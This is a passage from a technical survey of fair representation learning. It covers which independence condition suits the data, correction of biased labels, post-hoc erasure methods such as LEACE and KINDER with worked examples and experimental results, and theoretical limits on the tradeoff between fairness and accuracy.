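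Reweighting also requires every combination of y and s to occur. In Galstyan and colleagues' experiment, no 6 had the colour of a 5, so no reweighting could make digit and colour independent.

### Which independence fits the data

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a rule for choosing between the two kinds of independence. They want a model whose prediction would not change if s changed while everything s does not influence stayed fixed. Such a model can use only x*, the part of the input that s does not affect. Whether x* correlates with s depends on how the data arose.

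If the label y causes the features, as a disease causes shadows on a scan, x* is related to the sensitive attribute s only through y. For example, sick patients have the same shadows at both hospitals, but one hospital has more sick patients. In this case, the model's predictions should be independent of s given y. A marginal penalty, which pushes predictions to be independent of s overall, would remove legitimate information about the disease.

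If the features cause the label, the answer can be the opposite. Readers vote a product review helpful because of its text, so the text causes the label. Let s indicate whether the review is positive, and suppose book buyers both write more positive reviews and give more helpful votes. Writing quality, x*, may be unrelated to s overall. But among reviews with many votes, a negative one is less likely to have received its votes from book buyers, so it is more likely to be well written. Writing quality and s are therefore correlated once the label is known, so the rule requires marginal independence.

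The rule has an exception for data selected by label and attribute, for example by leaving out many of the positive reviews with few votes. If selection alone creates the correlation and x* causes the label without any contribution from s, label-conditional independence is the right condition even when the features cause the label.

Veitch and colleagues tested the rule on Amazon reviews of clothing, using a language model with either a marginal or a label-conditional MMD penalty. In one test, the label was the star rating, which causes the text, and they added marker words correlated with the rating. Changing the markers flipped 1.4% of predictions with the best label-conditional penalty and 2.8% with the best marginal one. In another test, the model predicted the product category, and the marginal penalty made it more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives than it was without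 a penalty. When the label was helpfulness, the marginal penalty gave the most robust accuracy as the correlation changed, as the rule predicts.

Reweighting fits the first situation better than the second, where features cause the label. In the second, x* and s can start out independent, and weights that make y independent of s can make x* and s dependent. Schrouff and colleagues therefore recommend a marginal penalty without weights in that case.

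A model can pass the right independence test and still use s, because the test compares groups and does not measure what would happen to one person if s changed. The rule also assumes that x* and s have no common cause of their own. If they do, the penalty removes more than necessary.

The causal structure of income data is harder to determine than that of scans. Education and occupation plausibly cause income, but sex may influence all three, and there is dispute over why sex and income correlate. Veitch and colleagues point out that their rule would select demographic parity for some causal structures and equalized odds for others. They leave open whether anyone should choose a fairness standard this way.

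### When the recorded label is biased

Label-conditional independence uses the recorded label as the standard for what z may reveal. Suppose again that doctors miss a quarter of the sick patients in group B. If 40% of each group has the disease, the records show 40% in group A and 30% in group B. A classifier that exactly reproduces the records satisfies label-conditional independence, yet it misses a quarter of the sick patients in group B. It would also meet the criterion of every method in this section that uses the recorded y.

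A marginal penalty would discourage the 10-percentage-point difference even if the disease really were rarer in group B.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Representation Learning with Unreliable Labels*, try to correct the label during training. Their autoencoder divides its coordinates into z and b, which holds the sensitive information, and penalises dependence between the two. Because s can still leak into z through the recorded label, they add a hidden "ideal" label, which the model computes from z. They assume that the recorded label depends on both the ideal label and b. Extra mutual-information terms let b account for part of the recorded label, so that the ideal label does not have to. If b alone predicts someone's recorded label well, the model treats that label as more likely to be biased.

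To test this, Zhang and colleagues flipped labels in a way that depended on the group and treated the original labels as ideal. On the Adult dataset, with sex as the sensitive attribute s, they report accuracy and the gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions. The corresponding gap in the original labels is 20 percentage points.

| Labels flipped | Variational fair autoencoder | New classifier trained on Zhang and colleagues' z | Their estimated ideal label |
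|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.5%, gap 19 | 82.5%, gap 18 | 82.7%, gap 17 |
| 20% | 81.6%, gap 39 | 83.2%, gap 20 | 83.1%, gap 19 |
| 30% | 78.3%, gap 22 | 80.1%, gap 19 | 81.1%, gap 17 |
| 40% | 77.7%, gap 49 | 74.8%, gap 33 | 80.9%, gap 19 |

The estimated label's gap stayed close to the original even with 40% of labels flipped. The middle column shows that someone who receives only z and trains a new classifier on badly biased labels brings much of the bias back, even though the encoder was designed to resist it. On COMPAS, the estimated label was about 3 points more accurate than the variational fair autoencoder, but its gap was no smaller overall, at 21 to 24 points compared with 15 in the original labels.

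These experiments cannot show that the method finds the right label in practice, because the researchers created the bias themselves, in the form the model assumes. Real records do not contain information about whether or how their labels are biased. If group B's recorded rate is 30%, doctors may have missed cases or the disease may be rarer in that group, and the same inputs, groups and recorded labels can fit both explanations. Correcting the labels helps if doctors missed cases, but creates false diagnoses if the disease is rarer.

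Even the choice of ideal labels in the test depends on such an assumption. Zhang and colleagues treat the original 20-point income gap in Adult as correct, but someone who attributes part of it to pay discrimination would want a different target. For a disease, a hospital could check the assumption by giving a more reliable diagnostic test to a random sample of patients from both groups, but no comparable test exists for what someone's income should have been.

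## Erasing the attribute from a finished representation

The defences described so far change how an encoder learns. Many organisations cannot do that because they use a large pretrained model that someone else built. They may lack the data and computers to retrain it, or receive only the vectors it computes. Erasure methods leave the encoder unchanged and edit each vector z afterwards. The user fits a function r on data from people whose sensitive attribute s is known, then passes on r(z) instead of z for everyone, including people whose s was not recorded.

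Erasing an attribute from a finished representation takes little compute. *KINDER* reports that fitting one erasure method, LEACE, on a set of hospital records took 1.4 seconds, compared with about 22 seconds for training even a small network. Hiding another attribute only requires another fit.

### From repeated projections to a single one

Iterative null-space projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues proposed in 2020, starts by training a linear classifier to predict s from z. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in z, so its prediction depends only on the component of z along the weight vector w. INLP removes that component, and the classifier then makes the same prediction for everyone. A new classifier may still be able to predict s from what remains, so the procedure repeats until new classifiers fail to do so.

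Each round of INLP also deletes any other information that lay along w. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) used INLP to remove part of speech (18 categories) from the word representations of the language model BERT. After 20 rounds, INLP had deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a probe could still predict part of speech better than always guessing the most common category. Their own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), deleted 17 dimensions.

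LEACE relies on the theorem that no linear predictor of s beats the best constant guess if and only if every group has the same average z. We can show that equal averages are enough by starting with any linear predictor and replacing each person's prediction with the average prediction for their group. With a convex loss, such as squared error or logistic loss, this cannot raise the average loss. Because the predictor is linear, a group's average prediction is the prediction at its average z. If all groups have the same average z, everyone now gets the same prediction, so some constant does at least as well as the original predictor. Equal averages are also equivalent to zero covariance between s and every number in z.

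Many edits make the averages equal, including replacing every z with zero. LEACE is the linear edit that does it with the smallest average squared change to z. It has three steps. Whitening subtracts the mean and rescales z so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Projection then removes the direction in which the whitened coordinates covary with s. Finally, LEACE undoes the whitening and restores the mean. For two groups, the steps combine into

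r(z) = z − c × [cᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c],

where μ is the mean of z, Σ its covariance matrix and c its covariance with s. The numerator cᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ) is the best linear prediction of s from z, measured from the average. LEACE therefore predicts s from z and subtracts a matching multiple of c. With more groups it removes one direction fewer than there are groups.

### LEACE in two dimensions

Suppose groups A and B are equally large, and 80% of A and 20% of B have a positive label. Let z consist of two numbers. The first is 1 for a positive label and −1 for a negative one, and the second is 1 for group A and −1 for group B. Their correlation is 0.6.

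Their sum and difference are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1.79 and 0.89, so dividing each by its standard deviation whitens the data. If the group is coded as 1 and −1, its covariance is 0.89 with the whitened sum and −0.45 with the whitened difference. Projection then removes the component along (0.89, −0.45).

| Label and group | Share of people | Original z | Whitened | Projected | Whitening undone |
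|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, A | 40% | (1, 1) | (1.12, 0) | (0.22, 0.45) | (0.4, 0) |
| Positive, B | 10% | (1, −1) | (0, 2.24) | (0.89, 1.79) | (1.6, 0) |
| Negative, A | 10% | (−1, 1) | (0, −2.24) | (−0.89, −1.79) | (−1.6, 0) |
| Negative, B | 40% | (−1, −1) | (−1.12, 0) | (−0.22, −0.45) | (−0.4, 0) |

LEACE deletes the second number and subtracts 0.6 times its value from the first. The average in group A is now 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 1.6 = 0, and the average in group B is also 0. Removing the direction c without whitening first would also equalise the averages, but it would change z by an average squared distance of 1.53 instead of 1.36.

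A logistic regression trained to predict the group from the erased z gives everyone a probability of 50%, as the theorem implies. But the rule "A if the first number is positive, otherwise B" is right 80% of the time. The theorem doesn't cover this rule because it concerns convex losses, and the number of wrong guesses is not a convex loss. The rule effectively recovers the label, and guessing the group from the label would also be right 80% of the time.

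A nonlinear probe does better still. Each of the four kinds of people has its own value of z, so a decision tree can identify everyone's group. Among people with a positive label, a single cut-off at 1 is enough. LEACE has equalised the groups' averages but left all the information about the group in z.

### What erasure does to later classifiers

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies, from which a classifier had to predict people's professions. They erased gender from BERT's representations and, for each profession, compared how often the classifier identified it correctly for men and for women. Erasure reduced the root-mean-square difference across professions from 19.8 to 8.4 percentage points, and accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the classifier on the erased representations raised accuracy to 78.1%, but the difference rose again to 15.8 points. Linear erasure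 equalises men's and women's average scores overall, but not within each profession.

A representation may also feed further layers of a network, which are nonlinear and can recover what a linear edit hides. Belrose and colleagues therefore applied LEACE at every layer of a language model, working from first to last because each edit changes the input to later layers. When they removed part-of-speech information this way from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, its error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing random directions left the error at 0.69, so the damage came from losing part-of-speech information, which the model needs to predict text.

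When s correlates with the label, LEACE also shrinks the label's signal. In the two-dimensional example, the average first number for positives drops from 1 to 0.64. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proposed SPLINCE, which removes the same direction c but keeps the covariance between z and the label unchanged. This is possible unless z's covariances with the label and with s point in the same direction.

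In the example, SPLINCE turns the four values into (0.625, 0.375), (2.5, 1.5) and their negatives. The average first number for positives is 1 again. But these points all lie on a single line, which is LEACE's line stretched and rotated. A new linear classifier can undo the stretch with smaller weights. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that linear models retrained without regularisation make the same predictions after SPLINCE as after LEACE. SPLINCE can still help when nobody retrains the classifier, or when regularisation discourages the large weights that LEACE's smaller signal would need.

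### Erasers for nonlinear leaks

Belrose and colleagues doubt that an eraser can stop all nonlinear probes without destroying z, unless its designer knows in detail how the data were generated. They suspect that erasing s is at least as hard as extracting it, and in the worst case z could contain s in encrypted form. Nonlinear erasers therefore usually target a particular family of probes. One extension of LEACE removes everything a quadratic function of z can detect. Other erasers protect against an adversary that uses a chosen kernel, but He and colleagues note that this protection does not extend to other adversaries.

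*KINDER* instead compares the groups directly. It first replaces z with 128 to 1,024 random waves, the same kind of features Louizos and colleagues used to approximate the MMD. It then averages the waves within each group and removes the directions in which the averages differ. Like the MMD with a Gaussian kernel, this can detect differences between groups with equal means in z, which LEACE misses.

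With two groups, the first-order version removes only one direction. The remaining waves can still contain most of the information in z, including nonlinear information about s. Higher-order versions also remove directions in which the waves vary differently between groups. With unlimited data, the theory guarantees that the chosen statistics are equal across groups, but full independence follows only if those statistics determine the whole distribution.

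The researchers tested three versions on tweets, with the writer's dialect as s. The table gives what remained of each difference, where 1 is the value before erasure:

| Version | Dependence on s (HSIC) | Difference in means | Difference in covariances | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 0.975 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 1 |
| Second order | 0.687 | 0.679 | 0.279 | 3 |
| Third order | 0.433 | 0.563 | 0.124 | 4 |

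The first row is surprising because the first-order version should eliminate the difference in means, which barely changed. The direction estimated during fitting may have been far from the true one. The third-order version cut the dependence by more than half. In a separate comparison on the same tweets, INLP left 0.56 of the dependence and KINDER left 0.46.

Most of the other tests measured how fairly a classifier treats the groups. On the biographies, averaged over three runs, the results were:

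| Method | Accuracy | Typical gap between men and women in the same profession (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 80.1% | 19.6 |
| INLP | 79.0% | 14.7 |
| LEACE | 79.4% | 13.0 |
| KINDER | 82.1% | 14.3 |

KINDER had the highest accuracy and LEACE had the smallest gap. Part of KINDER's gain in accuracy may come from the waves, which let a linear classifier draw curved boundaries whether or not s is erased. When the task was outlining structures in eye scans, the score for the worst-off combination of race, gender and ethnicity rose from 65.9 to 70.2 with KINDER and to 69.2 with LEACE. Both methods' results varied by about 5 points between runs.

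KINDER can also be a layer in a network during training. In predicting deaths in intensive care, this version kept accuracy at 92%. Accuracy fell to between 77% and 80% with erasers applied after training and followed by a new linear classifier. The researchers blame much of the fall on replacing the classifier. Accuracy is not very informative here because only 10% of patients died. The F1 score, which reflects how well a model finds the rare positive cases, rose from 41.7 to 46.2 with the built-in version. The gap between racial groups did not shrink, measuring 20.6 points without erasure and 22.1 with KINDER.

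A representation can produce fair predictions and still leak the sensitive attribute s, as the attack by Cerrato and colleagues showed. KINDER's evaluation would therefore be more informative if it included strong nonlinear probes for s, like those He and colleagues used against LEACE.

### Why one linear edit cannot satisfy both conditions

LEACE and SPLINCE make the groups' averages equal over the whole population. He and colleagues prove that when y and s correlate, such an edit cannot also make them equal within each label, unless it removes the linear signal about y. The proof applies the earlier split into within-label differences and a label term to the covariance between z and s:

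Cov(z,s) = (1 − q) Cov(z,s|y=0) + q Cov(z,s|y=1) + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

Here q is the share of people with a positive label, ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the shares of group A among positives and negatives, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the average z of positives and negatives. Erasure over the whole population makes the left side zero. If y and s correlate, ρ₁ and ρ₀ differ. If a linear label signal also remains, μ₁ and μ₀ differ too. The last term is then non-zero, so at least one of the within-label covariances must be non-zero to cancel it.

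In the two-dimensional example, with s coded as 1 for A and 0 for B, the last term for the erased first number is 0.25 × 0.6 × 1.28 = 0.192. The covariance within each label is −0.192, so the two cancel. If z had contained only the first number, which records the label, LEACE would have had nothing to cancel the last term with and would have deleted the number entirely.

This is the linear counterpart of the conflict between marginal and label-conditional independence described at the start. It applies to every method that equalises the groups' averages over the whole population, including SPLINCE, which deliberately keeps the label signal and so must leave a within-label leak. LEACE can leave one even when y and s are independent, because it removes a single direction, while the groups may differ along one direction among positives and another among negatives.

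### Where the lost accuracy goes

The cancellation also determines which predictions get worse. With random noise of standard deviation 1 added to the first number in the example, that number alone predicts the label with an AUC of 0.92 before erasure. LEACE still subtracts 0.6 times the second number, and the AUC drops to 0.79.

Consider pairs made up of one positive and one negative person. If both belong to the same group, LEACE shifts them equally and the AUC stays at 0.92. But 64% of the pairs combine a positive from A with a negative from B, and LEACE moves these two closer together, so their AUC falls to 0.71. In the reverse pairs, a positive from B and a negative from A, the AUC rises to 0.99, but only 4% of pairs are of this kind. He and colleagues give a formula for the pairs that lose:

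AUC = Φ((1 − base-rate gap) × Δ / √2),

where Δ is the distance between positives and negatives within a group, in standard deviations (2 in the example), and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula assumes normally distributed scores with equal spread and the same Δ in both groups. As the base-rate gap approaches 1, a linear classifier loses all ability to rank these pairs.

### An eraser that works within labels

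He and colleagues therefore change what the eraser removes. Their task-conditional version of LEACE computes the covariance between z and s separately among positives and among negatives, and removes those two directions after whitening. The custodian of the data needs both y and s to fit it. The result is one fixed linear edit, which applies to new people without knowing either. Afterwards, the covariance between z and s is exactly what the label accounts for:

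Cov(z,s) = (ρ₁ − ρ₀) × Cov(z,y).

In the noisy example, this eraser leaves the first number unchanged and replaces the second with 0.3 times the first. The AUC for predicting the label stays at 0.92, and among people with the same label, z carries no information about the group. Overall, z still predicts the group with an AUC of 0.75, because it predicts the label and the label is correlated with the group.

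The eraser has the same purpose as the label-conditional training methods but matches only averages, so nonlinear differences between groups with the same label can remain.

### Chest X-rays with and without a tube

He and colleagues tested the erasers on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The label was whether the patient had a collapsed lung, and the attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A hospital that shares representations for detecting collapsed lungs may not want to reveal who has had this treatment. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others.

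The main encoder was RAD-DINO, a model pretrained on other hospitals' chest X-rays. The researchers fitted each eraser on one set of patients, trained attackers on a second and scored them on a third. Attackers tested within diagnoses also received the true diagnosis. All figures are AUCs:

| | No erasure | LEACE | Task-conditional eraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
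| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, within diagnoses | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Chest tube, within diagnoses, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

LEACE lowered the linear probe's AUC by 0.176, while the task-conditional eraser lowered it by 0.042. Both left about the same leak within diagnoses, so LEACE's only added protection was against inferring the chest tube from the diagnosis itself. A test that ignores the diagnosis would wrongly rank LEACE higher, because the tube is easier to detect overall after task-conditional erasure.

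About 73% of the AUC that the linear probe lost under LEACE came from pairs in which one image had a tube and the other did not. The AUC for distinguishing collapsed lungs with a tube from healthy lungs without one fell from 0.949 to 0.614. For collapsed lungs without a tube, it fell only from 0.886 to 0.808. Cases with a tube were easier to detect before erasure, probably because the probe used the tube as a clue, and harder to detect afterwards. With the task-conditional eraser, the two AUCs were 0.887 and 0.854. Its advantage over LEACE on images without any tube shows that it did more than preserve the tube as a clue.

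The neural network's performance fell little under either eraser, since it could recover label information that LEACE hides from linear probes. Neither eraser stopped attackers who used neural networks from recovering the sensitive attribute. If a hospital expects its users to train only linear models, linear erasure will reduce those models' performance the most and still leave the attribute exposed to a nonlinear attacker.

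The linear attacker did slightly better after the task-conditional eraser than after LEACE, though only among patients without a collapsed lung. Few of them had a tube, so the eraser had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from about 100 such images. He and colleagues estimate that the squared distance left between the groups' averages, in whitened coordinates, is roughly

(d − 1) / (n p (1 − p)),

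for d dimensions and n people, of whom a share p have the attribute. Here that is nearly 8, so the averages could remain almost three standard deviations apart, although an attacker with little data could exploit only part of that distance.

Fitting the erasers on the images to be released removed this error. The linear attacker then scored 0.50 and 0.48 within the two diagnoses after the task-conditional eraser, and 0.56 and 0.53 after LEACE. The leakage that remains after LEACE comes from the conflict in the theorem, not from a shortage of data. A custodian who knows y and s for every image in a release can therefore get more protection by fitting the eraser on that release. However, a neural network still scored 0.655 within diagnoses after the task-conditional eraser and 0.740 after LEACE.

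Two other encoders gave similar results. LEACE lowered their linear probes' scores by about 0.17, and the task-conditional eraser avoided about three quarters of that loss. It leaked slightly more within diagnoses than LEACE did, by 0.02 to 0.03. In the same experiments, the scores of retrained linear probes differed by at most 0.009 between SPLINCE and LEACE, which supports the proof about SPLINCE.

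### A defence that adds the attribute

He and colleagues also tested post-hoc orthogonalisation, which other researchers had proposed for chest X-rays. It uses each patient's recorded s to subtract the average difference between the groups from z. This made the leak within diagnoses worse:

| Encoder | Neural-network attacker, no defence | After orthogonalisation |
|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.877 | 0.944 |
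| DINOv2 | 0.814 | 0.880 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.803 | 0.946 |

The two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose z contains only the first number, without noise. It is then 1 for positives and −1 for negatives, so it has no within-label leak. Its average is 0.6 in group A and −0.6 in group B. Subtracting each group's average gives positives a value of 0.4 in A and 1.6 in B, so anyone who knows the label can now determine the group from the result. LEACE cannot add information about s in this way because it computes the new vector from z alone, whereas orthogonalisation also uses s.

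### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

The X-rays provide only one label-attribute pair, with a very large base-rate gap of 77 percentage points. To see how the results depend on that gap, He and colleagues used the 85 pairs of CelebA facial attributes described earlier. Their gaps ranged from almost 0 to 68 points, with the largest for smiling and high cheekbones.

After LEACE, attackers who knew the label still predicted the attribute with an average within-label AUC of 0.86 to 0.90, depending on the encoder. LEACE left 92% to 97% of the original within-label leak. The task-conditional eraser lowered the AUC by less than 0.01 more than LEACE did.

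LEACE did little damage for most attribute pairs. The theory predicts this damage in pairs of people from different groups, where LEACE reduced a linear probe's overall AUC by 0.011 to 0.014 on average, and by 0.031 to 0.039 in the third of attribute pairs with the largest gaps. He and colleagues could predict this loss from the original representations to within about 0.003 on average, so a custodian can estimate it before erasure. On the X-rays, the same method predicted a loss of 0.146, but the actual loss was 0.128 because erasure was less complete on new patients.

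Before the main experiment, they specified the hypothesis that the task-conditional eraser would reduce this loss without noticeably increasing the within-label leak. The X-ray results supported it, although earlier exploratory work had already used those images. The hypothesis failed on CelebA, where they had not previously used the test photographs. The leak did not increase, but the reduction in loss was not statistically significant after they corrected for running twelve tests. The correction raised the p-values from 0.014–0.039 to 0.056–0.109.

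The average combines results that differed between strong and weak correlations. In the third of attribute pairs with the largest gaps, the task-conditional eraser avoided about two thirds of the loss. In the middle third it made almost no difference, and in the lowest third it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes two directions instead of one. This pattern fits the theory, but the breakdown by thirds was descriptive, not a planned test. The case for the task-conditional eraser is therefore strongest when y and s correlate strongly, and LEACE is the simpler choice when they hardly correlate.

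An eraser that is both nonlinear and label-conditional would address the leak that neither linear method stops, but He et al. did not build one. *KINDER* describes an optional version that keeps a separate average for each combination of group and label. Comparing those averages only within each label would extend the task-conditional idea to nonlinear differences, but comparing them all with one overall average would remove the label's own signal.

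## What blocking the leak costs in accuracy

All the defences described so far can make a model's predictions worse. LEACE, for instance, lowered a linear probe's AUC for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. Part of such a loss may be unavoidable, because a representation z that predicts the label y well has to reveal something about the sensitive attribute s when y and s correlate. The rest comes from the method, and a better method would avoid it.

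### The errors that independence forces

Suppose z has the same distribution in two groups, a and b. A classifier that uses only z then gives positive predictions to the same share r of both groups. Let p_a and p_b be the base rates and e_a and e_b the error rates. Within a group, the share of positive predictions can differ from the share of positive labels only through errors, so |p_a − r| ≤ e_a and |r − p_b| ≤ e_b. If a has the higher base rate, it follows that

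p_a − p_b = (p_a − r) + (r − p_b) ≤ e_a + e_b.

Zhao and Gordon showed that if a classifier selects two groups at the same rate, the groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in their base rates. On the Adult dataset, that difference is 19.7 percentage points, so the error rate must be at least 9.85% for men, women or both. If the classifier selects one group more often than the other, the minimum sum falls by the difference in selection rates.

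An idealised version of Adult shows that a classifier can reach this minimum, and who then bears the errors. Suppose the inputs revealed everyone's income class and sex exactly. An encoder could sort people into three categories that are equally common among men and women:

| Category | Share of each sex | Men in it | Women in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3% | High earners | High earners |
| 2 | 19.7% | High earners | Low earners |
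| 3 | 69.0% | Low earners | Low earners |

The category reveals nothing about sex, and a classifier that sees only the category has to treat everyone in category 2 alike. If it predicts a high income for them, it is wrong about 19.7% of women and no men, which is 6.4% of all people because women are a third of the dataset. If it predicts a low income, it is wrong about 19.7% of men and no women, or 13.3% of all people. If it chooses at random for each person, with equal odds, it is wrong about 9.85% of each sex. The error rates for men and women add up to 19.7% in all three cases, but a designer who minimises the total number of errors will choose to predict a high income, so all the errors will fall on women, the smaller group.

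Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, measure the same loss in bits. If the input determines both y and s, the most that an independent z can retain about a yes-or-no label is

I(z;y) = H(y) − base-rate gap × H(s).

In the example, categories 1 and 3 determine income. In category 2, income depends entirely on sex, so 0.91 bits of uncertainty about income remain for 19.7% of people. The average loss is 0.18 bits of the label's roughly 0.8 bits of information about income. The earlier inequality for divided autoencoders guaranteed a loss of at least 0.037 bits. The other 0.14 bits are still in z, but only someone who also knows a person's sex can use them.

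Zhao and colleagues found a similar limit for numerical labels. If the label y and the sensitive attribute s have a correlation of ρ, and the average of s is the same for every value of the representation z, then z can explain at most 1 − ρ² of the variance in y. With a correlation of 0.6, z therefore leaves at least 36% of the variance in y unexplained.

Real data are noisier than the idealised example, and this changes what the bounds imply. Zhao and Gordon's ordinary network, trained without any protection, had error rates on Adult that add up to 0.275. That is already more than 0.197, so the bound does not show that independence would have required a single additional error. Zhao and colleagues also offer a test for whether a representation is worse than necessary. It flags z if

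I(z;s) / I(y;s) + H(y|z) / (base-rate gap × H(s)) > 1.

This form of the test also assumes that the input determines the label. On Adult, H(y|z) is at least 0.31 bits for a model as accurate as Zhao and Gordon's, so the second term alone is about 1.7. The test would flag any such model, however well trained.

### What an adversary cost on Adult

Zhao and Gordon trained the same network with and without an adversary that tried to predict sex from its last hidden layer. They report the sum and difference of the error rates for men and women, from which each rate can be calculated. An error is a prediction that differs from the income class recorded in the census.

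| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Men's error | Women's error | Gap in selection rates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 19.5% | 8.0% | 18.9 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 19.7% | 8.1% | 19.0 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 19.6% | 9.0% | 11.3 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 20.1% | 9.5% | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 23.6% | 12.4% | 2.8 |
| Always predicting a low income | 24.6% | 31.0% | 11.3% | 0 |

Up to a weight of 5, the selection gap fell by more than four fifths, while the overall error rate rose by only 0.9 percentage points. Women's error rate rose by about 1.5 points and men's by about 0.6.

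The smaller group also has to change more under the best possible rule. According to *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026), the most accurate classifier for a given selection gap uses a separate cut-off for each group. Instead of selecting everyone whose probability of a positive label exceeds 50%, it raises one group's cut-off and lowers the other's by

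λ / (2 × the group's share of the population),

where λ grows as the permitted gap shrinks. With λ = 0.1 on Adult, the cut-off would be 57% for men and 35% for women. Selecting one more woman raises the women's rate about twice as much as rejecting one more man lowers the men's rate, so changing decisions about women closes the gap with fewer errors. The adversarial network did not set cut-offs this way, but the errors it added followed the same pattern.

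Raising the weight from 5 to 50 added 3.5 points of error and reduced the selection gap by only 0.4 points. At a weight of 50, the error rate for women was higher than if the network had predicted a low income for every woman. At least 2.5 points of the added error came from poor training. Changing a random 12.5% of the weight-5 network's predictions to "low income" would shrink the gap to 2.8 points, the same as with a weight of 50, but the overall error would be 17.6% instead of 20.1%.

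The cheap result at a weight of 5 also has a price that the error rate does not show. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that a classifier with the same true-positive and false-positive rates in both groups has an overall error of at least

min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − selection gap / base-rate gap),

where p is the share of positive labels in the whole population. For Adult and a selection gap of 3.2 points, this gives 20.6%. The network's error was only 16.6%, so it must have treated men and women in the same income class differently. It kept its accuracy by offsetting the label's contribution with a within-label difference, as marginal independence requires.

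Zhao and Gordon also hoped that matching the groups' representations would bring their error rates closer together. They proved that the difference in error rates is at most the sum of the noise in the labels, the distance between the groups' distributions, and the disagreement between the best rules for each group. The adversary reduces only the distance. In the experiment, men's error rate stayed between 10.6 and 11.6 points above women's at every weight.

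### How much signal nearly fair features can keep

Someone who shares z may want both kinds of independence, so that every later classifier has equal selection rates and equal error rates across groups. The decomposition given earlier shows why this is impossible for a useful z. If z has the same distribution in both groups, overall and within each label, the equation reduces to the base-rate gap multiplied by the difference between z's distributions for positives and negatives, and this product must be zero. Matsui Smola and Smola conclude that when base rates differ, such features carry no information about the label.

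They then ask how much signal z can keep if it satisfies the conditions only approximately. For a yes-or-no decision, let ε be the gap in selection rates, and let ρ be the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates. The signal in a group is its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, which is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for useless ones. Rearranging the decomposition gives

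signal ≤ (ε + ρ) / base-rate gap.

This limit is a straight line on a graph of signal against total unfairness, ε + ρ. Keeping a signal of 0.6 requires a total unfairness of at least 11.9 points on the version of Adult tested, where the base-rate gap is 19.9 points. On COMPAS, comparing Black and white defendants, the gap is 13.2 points and the minimum is 7.9. On Californian census data, comparing the incomes of white and non-white people, the minimum is only 5.2 because the gap is 8.6 points.

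Any classifier with equal error rates in both groups lies exactly on the line because ρ is zero. The earlier Adult example, which selected 60% of high earners and 5% of low earners of either sex, has a signal of 0.55 and a selection gap of 10.8 points. Rejecting a random half of the people regardless of z moves the classifier down the line. This halves the signal to 0.275 and the gap to 5.4 points, but raises the overall error from 13.6% to 19.1%. It harms high earners of both sexes whom the classifier would otherwise have selected.

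The line continues only up to the strongest signal that is possible with equal error rates. Beyond that point, more signal requires treating the groups differently within a label, and the best attainable results bend away below the line. Matsui Smola and Smola compute this frontier, the set of best attainable combinations of signal and unfairness, in three steps:

1. They train a model to estimate each person's probability of a positive label, always scoring people whom the model has not seen in training.
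2. In each group, they allow a lottery over cut-offs, so that the rule might use a cut-off of 40% for some people and 55% for others. Selection rates and error rates are then weighted averages of the rates at each cut-off.
3. For each permitted level of unfairness, they find the lottery with the strongest signal. Everything in this problem is linear in the weights, so a standard algorithm (a linear program) finds the exact optimum for the estimated scores.

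The rule needs to know each person's group to choose the lottery.

The results show who pays for equal error rates. The table gives the strongest signal that any cut-off achieves in each group, averaged over ten random splits of the data:

| Dataset | Harder group to predict | Easier group to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.633 | 0.730 |
| COMPAS | 0.306 | 0.369 |
| Californian census | 0.636 | 0.644 |

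With equal error rates, the strongest common signal exactly equaled the harder group's maximum on every split of every dataset, so the loss came entirely from the easier group. That loss was substantial on Adult and COMPAS but tiny on the census data.

On new people, the rules for Adult and the census data were close to the line, with unfairness 1.09 and 1.005 times the minimum for their signal. On COMPAS the ratio was 1.87, but the dataset has only 5,278 defendants, so even a rule exactly on the line could produce a ratio that high by chance.

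### How far the encoders fell short

Matsui Smola and Smola also trained three kinds of fair encoder over a range of fairness weights: Edwards and Storkey's adversarial encoder, a variational encoder with an MMD penalty like that of Louizos and colleagues, and Zemel and colleagues' prototypes. They then made decisions with a logistic regression on the resulting features. None of these decisions lay above the line, but this follows from algebra, so it is not evidence for the theorem. Most lay well below the line, so they were less fair than they had to be given their signal.

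The features were often better than those decisions suggest. When the researchers ran their linear program on scores computed from the features, the best setting of each method kept 93% to 98% of the signal available from the original inputs on Adult, and practically all of it on COMPAS and the census data. Much of the shortfall therefore probably came from the decision rule, a logistic regression with a 50% cut-off. That cut-off suits accuracy but misses many positives when they are rare, which lowers the signal. However, the comparison does not show that the features hid the group, and the setting that kept the most signal may have given little protection.

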